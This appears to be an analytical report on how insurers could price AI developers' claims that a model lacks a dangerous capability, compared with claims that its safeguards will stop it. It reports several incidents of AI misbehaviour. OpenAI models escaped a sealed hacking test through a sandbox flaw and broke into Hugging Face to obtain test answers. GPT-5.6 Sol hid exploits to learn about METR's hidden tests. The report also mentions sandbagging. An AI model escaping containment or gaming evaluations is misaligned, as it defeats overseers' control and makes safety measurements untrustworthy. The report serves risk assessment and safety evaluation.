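# How insurers could price claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

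## Insurance, underwriting and two kinds of safety claim

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer charges a business a fee and agrees to pay the compensation the business comes to owe people it has harmed. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) models want this cover. Before providing it, an insurer must judge how likely a model is to cause serious harm. The company that built the model can offer two different reassurances. It can say that the model is unable to do a given dangerous thing, or that the model is able to do it but safeguards will stop it.

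The two kinds of safety claim rest on different evidence and go wrong in different ways, so an insurer has reason to charge differently for them, though no known insurer does so yet.

### An application for cover

Suppose a company sells online access to a language model it has trained. Its greatest fear is that a customer will use the model to break into a hospital's computer network, and that the hospital will sue the company for supplying the means. The company applies for liability insurance. The application goes to an underwriter, who decides whether to insure the company, at what price and on what terms.

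The underwriter will ask about revenue, customers and past lawsuits, as for any business, and then about what the model can do, who may use it and what it may do without a person's approval. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise underwriters to ask about safeguards and the applicant's governance of AI. They also want insurers to run or require performance tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover. In practice, insurers do this unevenly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance. It also cites a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association,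 which found that insurers collect little data on applicants' use of AI.

Some invented figures show how the insurer uses the answers. Suppose the underwriter estimates that the hospital lawsuit has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year and would cost $20 million. The insurer offers a policy limit, the most it will pay, of $10 million. It sets a deductible, the amount the company must pay first, of $500,000. If the hospital wins, the company pays the first $500,000, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the company pays the remaining $9.5 million.

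The insurer's expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. The premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher because it must also cover the insurer's expenses and a risk load, an amount for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer holds against bad years. If the premium is $200,000, an insurer with a hundred such policies collects $20 million a year and pays out $10 million on average, a loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) of 50 per cent.

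An exclusion specifies losses the insurer will not pay for at all. Insurers often add one through an endorsement, which is an amendment to a standard policy. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Here the insurer might keep the first $2 million of its own loss and pay a reinsurer part of the premium to cover the other $8 million.

The calculation depends on the estimate of 1 in 100. If the probability is 3 in 100, the expected loss is $300,000, which a $200,000 premium would not cover. A motor insurer can base its estimate on a long record of past accidents. Nobody has such a record for AI models that help with serious cyberattacks, so the underwriter has to rely on what the applicant can show about the model.

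### Two statements about one hazard

A capability-absence claim is a statement that a model cannot perform a specified harmful task, even when someone competent tries to make it do so. The applicant might claim that its model cannot carry out an attack on a defended hospital network, from first entry to the destruction of data, even when a skilled tester has good tools and has switched the safeguards off. The claim would mean little if the safeguards were left on, because a model that declines a request may still have the skill. The claim also needs to define the task carefully, because a model that cannot run a whole attack may still write a convincing fraudulent email.

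A behavioural safeguard is a measure that stops a capable model from doing harm. The applicant might have trained the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, put filters on what goes in and comes out, and set staff to watch for suspicious accounts. An applicant who relies on these measures concedes that the skill is there. (An enforced limit, such as cutting off a model's network access, is different again, since it holds whatever the model tries to do.)

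An incident in July 2026 showed that a developer can lose the basis for one kind of claim and still make the other. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their guardrails turned off for the test. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they believed the test answers were stored. Afterwards, OpenAI could hardly tell an underwriter that those models were unable to break into a real company, but it could still argue that the guardrails, when on, would prevent them from doing so.

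Anthropic is in much the same position with its Mythos model, which has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted organisations. For a serious cyberattack, therefore, only the makers of weaker models can make the capability-absence claim, while the makers of the strongest have to argue from safeguards and restricted access.

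The two kinds of claim also fail differently. A capability-absence claim can be false from the start because the testers did not try hard enough to find the capability, or it can become false later when someone retrains the model or gives it better tools. A safeguard fails when an attacker finds a way round it. A thief who copies the model's files can also run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. If the model really lacks the capability, the copy will lack it too, at least until someone trains it in.

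### Who can make the claims

The applicant so far has been a developer, the company that trains the model. A deployer is a business that uses a model, usually one trained by another company, to answer customers, screen job applicants or move money. It can tell an underwriter how it uses the model, including which payments the system may make and who approves them, but it mostly relies on the developer's word about what the model itself can do.

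A deployer has little recourse if the developer's safety claim is wrong. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that paid $120,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most $120,000. The large developers indemnify customers against intellectual-property claims but, according to CSIS, not against AI-driven cyberattacks, fraud or bodily injury.

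Underwriters find applicants who control the model easier to deal with. In October 2024, the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for those that use services such as ChatGPT. Developers are best placed to make a capability-absence claim, but they also have the largest possible losses, so they find it hardest to buy enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks but faces lawsuits that run into the billions. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

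### Berliner's test of insurability

Why is cover so thin? Insurers commonly answer that kind of question with a checklist that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. It has nine criteria. Five are actuarial:

- whether losses occur at random
- the maximum possible loss
- the average loss
- how often losses happen
- how much more the applicant knows than the insurer (information asymmetry)

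The two market criteria are whether buyers will pay an adequate premium and whether the coverage limits are acceptable. The last two criteria are whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and whether the law permits it.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the list to generative AI. It judged that, under traditional insurance models, generative AI violates three of the criteria (maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry), strains five and comfortably meets one. It acknowledged that such ratings are subjective.

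The average loss is hard to estimate because losses vary so widely. CSIS cites cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. The maximum loss is hard to bound because many policyholders may run the same model. Trout and colleagues count three developers behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

Information asymmetry causes two problems for insurers. Moral hazard occurs when insured parties take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Adverse selection occurs when worse risks tend to buy cover and the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. The Geneva Association found a hint of adverse selection in its survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, where firms that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. It adds that insurers struggle to verify developers' safety measures, especially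 for open-source models that others can modify.

The two safety claims relate to these criteria differently. If the applicant's model cannot attack a network, the insurer can leave the hospital lawsuit out of its calculation, which removes one possible source of a very large loss. A working safeguard makes the lawsuit less likely but does not reduce the loss if it happens. Both claims involve information asymmetry, because the developer knows how thoroughly it tested and the insurer has to find out.

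### The market in late 2026

Most insured AI risk sits in policies that never mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that general liability, professional and cyber policies absorbed AI losses because they did not exclude them. CSIS cites an estimate from AIUC and its co-authors that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, is silent and unpriced. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 per cent of medium-to-large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI.

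Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional endorsements. It did so because insurers had asked for a way to deal with the new exposure, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's account of the endorsements in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

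The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Neither safety claim affects whether a model meets this definition, so a model with no hacking ability falls under it just as Mythos does.

Some insurers have drafted wider exclusions. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. But insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own, and the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler in July that insurers were still making up their minds. An exclusion may also be hard to apply to cyberattacks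 because, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out, it can be difficult to prove that AI was involved.

A small group of insurers instead covers AI risk explicitly. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million for failures such as inaccurate output, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. In January 2026, Testudo began selling a policy for companies facing lawsuits over generative AI, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Snape (2026) writes in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that such policies are becoming more common, though much of the exposure still spans older kinds of insurance.

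One of the newest AI liability policies comes from the cyber insurer Cowbell, which will sell it from January 2027 to American businesses that deploy AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes its trigger, an "AI Incident". Examples are an AI tool that exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, or makes fraudulent payments after someone manipulates it. This trigger suits deployers because it depends on how the tool behaves and whether controls work, and deployers can answer for their controls.

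### A count of what insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of this market. It lists 55 threats, from fabricated answers to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that name AI risk, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings as affirmative (the insurer says it covers the threat), silent, excluded, or without a public position. They settled disagreements by discussion, favouring the more cautious code.

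| Code | Pairings | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position or not applicable | 969 | – |

The first row likely overstates affirmative coverage. Leung and colleagues coded public statements, such as product pages and press releases, and any public filings, but did not examine executed contracts. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract would decide any real claim. They call the result an upper bound and expect that coding from contract wording would give a much smaller affirmative share.

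A second map, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by the broker Aon, shows far less cover. CSIS reports that it marks 90 of 112 pairings of AI risks with standard corporate policies as excluded. The two maps measure different things, because Aon's leaves out the specialist products that account for most of Leung and colleagues' affirmative codes. It also pairs many risks with policies that were never meant to cover them, such as patent infringement with employment cover.

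Leung and colleagues also sort the threats into four tiers, using a shortened version of Berliner's list with six criteria. The insured tier includes fabricated answers, copyright infringement and model drift (a model's slow loss of accuracy as the world changes). Employees' unapproved use of AI falls mostly in the silent tier. The third tier holds risks that insurers exclude, which Leung and colleagues treat as a choice by particular insurers rather than proof that the risks are uninsurable. The fourth tier is outside ordinary insurance and holds systems whose design leaves them open to data theft, companies' deliberate misstatements about their AI, and the failure of one model on which many policyholders depend.

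Insurance cover does not seem to follow harm very closely. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, model drift had seven affirmative codes and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes. This is some reason to doubt that product pages reflect a worked-out view of risk.

### Whether anyone prices capability-absence claims

No insurer is publicly known to set a separate price for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and no known published rating plan, the schedule an insurer uses to calculate premiums, does so. The closest is a proposal by Trout and colleagues that insurers use performance test scores to help set premiums, and vary the rate with a system's specifications and safeguards. Under this proposal, a poor score on a test of hacking skill could lower the premium. Trout and colleagues say the rating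 schedule itself still has to be developed.

Leung and colleagues find a similar gap in pricing. Public products do not appear to adjust premiums for how a customer has configured its system, for example whether an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. An underwriter could check that configuration far more easily than it could check that a model lacks a skill.

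Insurers may already use test results in pricing more than public records show. Several of the AI policies are surplus-lines insurance, an American category for unusual risks in which insurers generally do not need regulators to approve their rates. An underwriter may also lower a quote for an applicant with persuasive test results without publishing the reason.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that existing methods of evaluating models, which mostly score them on fixed tasks, were not designed for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Reinsurance News reports a stronger claim from Ed Pocock, the firm's global head of cyber security, who says that without independent evaluation, nobody can price a model meaningfully and insurers could end up charging for uncertainty instead of risk. If so, a developer whose model lacks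 the dangerous capability would pay much the same as one whose model has it.

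## Evidence that a model cannot do something

A developer that wants a lower premium because its model lacks a dangerous capability must first convince the underwriter that the capability is absent. The evidence is nearly always a set of tests that the model has failed. Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for a structured case, built on such tests, that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question.

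An inability argument is one kind of safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in dangerous industries write safety cases to justify running a plant, an aircraft or a railway. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the first formal safety cases came from Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues adapted the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Several of them worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. They used four categories of argument from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. Inability corresponds to a capability-absence claim, and control to a claim that safeguards will hold. Trustworthiness means that a capable model will reliably behave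 well. Deference means that developers rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the four. It was also the argument developers mostly relied on in 2024.

### From a feared attack to a test score

The template starts from the conclusion a developer wants to reach, that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues break this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also list "defeaters", the ways a claim could be false.

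Goemans and colleagues separate familiar attacks from novel ones. Testers can try the familiar kinds on the model. They can't list novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to show that it will watch for them after release, revise the safety case if it finds one, and take the model offline in an emergency. Part of the argument therefore depends on what the developer does later. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives against withdrawing a product.

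For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical person without security expertise, the method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the AI model will raise this person's skill to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next category up. The developer has to test at least the risk models that demand the least skill, because an AI model that cannot help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.

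Testers cannot have a model attack a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks, which are exercises on which performance should rise and fall with performance in the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.

Each set needs a pass mark, and the best way to choose one is to test people. In an invented example, non-experts with only an internet search solve 10 per cent of the challenges and apprentices solve 40 per cent. If non-experts using the AI model still solve about 10 per cent, they have gained nothing that matters for this risk model.

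The developer next decides how to run the test. In an uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help and testers measure the improvement. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, alone or with hints. Goemans and colleagues want developers to run automated tests as well, because a skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that does better than a person using the model through a chat window.

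Suppose the model stays below the apprentice mark in every setting. The developer then argues that because the model did not pass the proxy tasks, it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level, and this risk model is therefore of no concern. That argument holds only if the testers made no material errors, which an independent review can check, and drew out everything the model could do.

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a broader safety case for catastrophic risks. They divide the claim into capability "red lines" and look for evidence that the model falls short of each. They do not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

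### The weakest link

The weakest part of the evidence is the claim that testers drew out everything the model could do. Outside experts can criticise the list of risk models, experiments with people can calibrate the pass marks, and a second laboratory can rerun the test. There is no comparable check on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Claiming that elicitation was complete means claiming that no untried method would work better.

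Goemans and colleagues set a demanding standard for tests meant to cover the most serious attackers. Testers should refine their prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work in steps, and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of the task. They should repeat this until the gains become small, and ideally until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. But testers may not know the best methods, because some people who find better ones have reasons to keep them private. A national intelligence service, for example, may hold a secret collection of software flaws that would make better training data than any tester has.

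Developers can allow for unexpected improvement by setting the pass mark well below the level of real danger. A model that scores under the mark could then improve unexpectedly and still not reach that level. An underwriter can use the same margin to judge how strong the evidence is. If the danger level is 60, a score of 5 is much better evidence of inability than a score of 55, although both are below the danger level.

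The proxy tasks are probably not the weakest part of this evidence, despite their faults. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that capture-the-flag challenges lack realism, are limited in complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. These faults mostly make the challenges easier than real attacks, so failing them is good evidence of inability, though passing them proves little about a real network. Once models pass, the developer has to move to harder tests, where failure is weaker evidence because it can have many causes other than a lack of skill.

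### Reasons a model fails a test it could pass

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games unrelated to hazards, provides a clear example of weak elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the software that connected the model to the games. That software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record of play grew too long, dropped the oldest part. OpenAI tripled the scores by keeping the reasoning and compressing the record instead of cutting it.

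Two changes by OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, and Sol solved all six levels. Anyone relying on the leaderboard would have concluded that these models could not play the game.

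OpenAI had good reason to look for those settings, because a higher puzzle score makes the company look better. The incentive reverses when the test measures a dangerous capability and the developer wants to report a low score to its insurer. Goemans and colleagues similarly worry that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

A test can also miss a capability because it gives the model too little computing time. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI allowed, 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A failure at 10 million tokens would have been weak evidence of what the model could do with ten times as many. Criminals hoping for a ransom of several million dollars can afford a large token budget.

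A model can also seem less capable because it was tested without the right tools. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ranked models by the cyber threat they posed. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, adding an inexpensive program eliminated the differences between them. An underwriter who had charged less to insure the lowest-ranked models would have given a discount for missing software that any attacker could add.

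The same tests show how testers can mistake a refusal for an inability. One model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for security work carried out the same task. To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, testers have to remove refusals first or count them separately.

Booz Allen's strongest evidence of inability came from a realistic test in which all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. But the test covered only one flaw, and Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of others elsewhere.

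The scoring rules can also affect how capable a model appears. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing software. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

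Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense in a test of whether a model can write good software, but it could be badly misleading as evidence that a model cannot hack, because finding and exploiting a bug in the test is itself a small piece of hacking. An underwriter should therefore ask for the records of individual runs as well as the final score.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

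### Three grounds for the claim, and what retraining does to them

Tests of a model as its developer ships it don't show what it could do if an attacker trained it further. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, and a thief can do it to a stolen copy of any other model. How well a claim that a model lacks a capability holds up after further training depends largely on why the model lacks it.

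The simplest reason a model cannot do something is that it never became good enough at it. OpenAI tested such a claim in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers acted as attackers, using a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by trial and error, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

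Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights had not been released. In both fields, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for strong safeguards before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the model's level.

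This is close to the evidence an underwriter would want. OpenAI tried to disprove its own claim, using training resources that few attackers could match. But it ran the study while deciding whether to release the model, and could use only the training methods available in mid-2025. The model's files have circulated since then. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight than one for a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

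A model may also lack a capability because its developer removed the relevant material from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by building a multi-stage filter to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. They measured the models' knowledge of biological threats with questions on related but less sensitive material.

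O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. The models resisted this retraining substantially, more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. They did no worse on unrelated tasks.

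The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and a competent attacker can find such information. For an insurer, the results therefore support a claim that the model does not know certain facts, but not that it cannot help someone who has found the right documents.

Filtering is also unlikely to work as well for hacking as it did for biology. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks and attributes any skill at them mainly to general improvement. If hacking skill grows out of programming skill, filtering it out would also remove much of the programming skill that customers pay for.

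The third approach, called unlearning, is to train a finished model further until it no longer produces the dangerous knowledge. This is far cheaper than starting again with filtered data, but it belongs to a group of methods that O'Brien and colleagues found fragile. They report that safety fine-tuning and other techniques applied after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, while their filtered models withstood thousands.

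Unlearning probably mostly blocks access to knowledge that remains in the parameters, so a little training can restore it. If so, an underwriter would do better to treat unlearning as a behavioural safeguard than as proof that the capability is gone. The claim that the model "cannot" do something deserves more credit only if the developer can say how many steps of retraining the unlearning withstood, on what data and with what loss.

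These experiments do not allow all three approaches to be ranked on one scale, because OpenAI trained its model to be as capable as possible and compared it with a stronger one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured the return of particular knowledge in much smaller models. Based on the experiments, a good question for an underwriter to ask any applicant is what happened when someone tried to train the capability into the model.

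### How a claim expires

A claim that a model lacks a capability can be correct when the developer makes it and wrong a few months later. Results from AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly this can happen. Each range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish, chaining many steps and recovering when one fails.

| Range | Design | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
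| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; no earlier model succeeded |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger defences and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

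AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. It had built the range with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. The median successful run cost about $429 in computing for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

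The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right condition for judging a claim that a model lacks a capability, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the public versions.

The test had other limits. No security team was watching the network, so a model did not have to avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. OpenAI could therefore say that nobody has shown its models breaking into such a network from outside. This would be a weak basis for a discount, because the lack of a test does not show that the models would fail one. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

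GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports AISI's comment that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A developer might have been less careful and presented the failures as proof that its model could not break into a well-defended company.

Results from a different test support that caution. The security firm Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says that Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. Sol could therefore already do some difficult hacking even though it never beat Zero Energy, so its failure there supports only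 a narrow claim about one network under one set of conditions.

The rise from Sol to Astra took only months. Suppose OpenAI had bought a one-year policy when it released Sol, based on a claim that its models could not take over a network like Zero Energy. By mid-November it was preparing to sell GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over such a network. With more than half of the policy year left, the claim might still be true of Sol but would no longer describe the company's products.

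A claim can also stop applying to a product whose name hasn't changed. The name Mythos Preview referred to at least two versions of Anthropic's model. The first could not complete Cooling Tower, but the second did so in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An insurer that recorded only the product name could have been relying on a claim about a version that customers no longer used.

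Evidence that a model lacks a capability can go out of date even if the model never changes, because better prompts, tools and training data appear after the test. This is the main threat to claims about open-weight models such as gpt-oss. Engineers in older industries already allow for such changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that its owners maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Goemans and colleagues likewise want the developer to attach a written procedure for revising the case when circumstances change.

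An underwriter who accepts an argument that a model lacks a capability needs the date of the tests, the exact version of the model and the testers' methods. It would also make sense to agree in advance on what will trigger a new test, such as a new model or any large jump in a similar model's results.

### The hazards still open to an inability argument

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability no longer holds for the leading models and serious hacking, as the Mythos example suggested. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's system card rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's framework. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called their cyber capabilities the strongest of any model the company had released.

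Their successors followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Anthropic would not need two versions if the model were incapable in those fields.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help make known kinds and CB-2 if it can help make novel ones. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it relies on safeguards for known weapons and still argues that the models cannot help make novel ones.

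*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence behind the latest judgement. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours and the help of Mythos 5.2 to work on two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged which technical details mattered and how original its ideas were.

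The case for inability rests on those low feasibility scores and failures of judgement, since the other figures show that the model saves experts a great deal of work. Elicitation may also have been weak. The teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model's limits, so better software might have raised the scores.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model does not reach CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed that decision. Insurers should share this complaint, because a claim that a model is below a threshold is hard to test if the threshold has no number, and the developer can also redefine it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. If a policy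 quoted only the name "CB-2", its meaning could change even if the model did not, so it would be safer for the policy to describe the task the model is said to be unable to do.

Automated AI research is the other field in which Anthropic still relies on the argument that its models lack the capability. In July it said that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. By November that judgement had become more contentious. Mowshowitz objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The outcome of the dispute matters little to a liability insurer, because faster research does not in itself injure anyone who could sue.

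Developers of weaker models can still argue that their models cannot hack, provided they define the task narrowly and repeat the tests as methods improve. The largest developers can argue inability mainly for rare catastrophes such as a novel biological weapon. For a risk like the hospital lawsuit, they have to rely on safeguards.

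## Evidence that safeguards will stop a capable model

A developer that concedes its model could help someone break into the hospital's network must show the underwriter how reliably its safeguards prevent this, and what happens when they fail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025, all of which commit the company to safeguards on released models. Such commitments are easy to find, but evidence that the safeguards work is harder to collect and interpret.

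### Refusals, filters and account monitoring

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that a harmful request that gets past one may still meet another.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but its effectiveness can change from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's commercial products. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. An underwriter therefore cannot assume that a newer model will refuse at least as reliably as its predecessors.

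Refusals also depend on where people use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions to each conversation. A business that connects the model to its own software may leave them out.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check conversations and block those that look dangerous. For hacking, Anthropic uses two in sequence. A simple detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends any that seem related to hacking to a language model, which examines them. The results from both classifiers together determine whether to block the conversation.

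A developer might use two filters in sequence to block fewer innocent users. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people use the model in a day and 100 of them are attackers. A single filter that wrongly stops 1 per cent of innocent users would block about 10,000 of them to catch at most 100 attackers. If a second filter reviews only the flagged conversations and clears 95 per cent of the innocent ones, only about 500 innocent users are blocked. But the second filter cannot catch attacks that the first one missed, and it may wrongly clear some that the first one caught. If the first filter catches 99 of the 100 attackers and the second confirms 98 per cent of those, the pair stops about 97, two fewer than the first filter alone.

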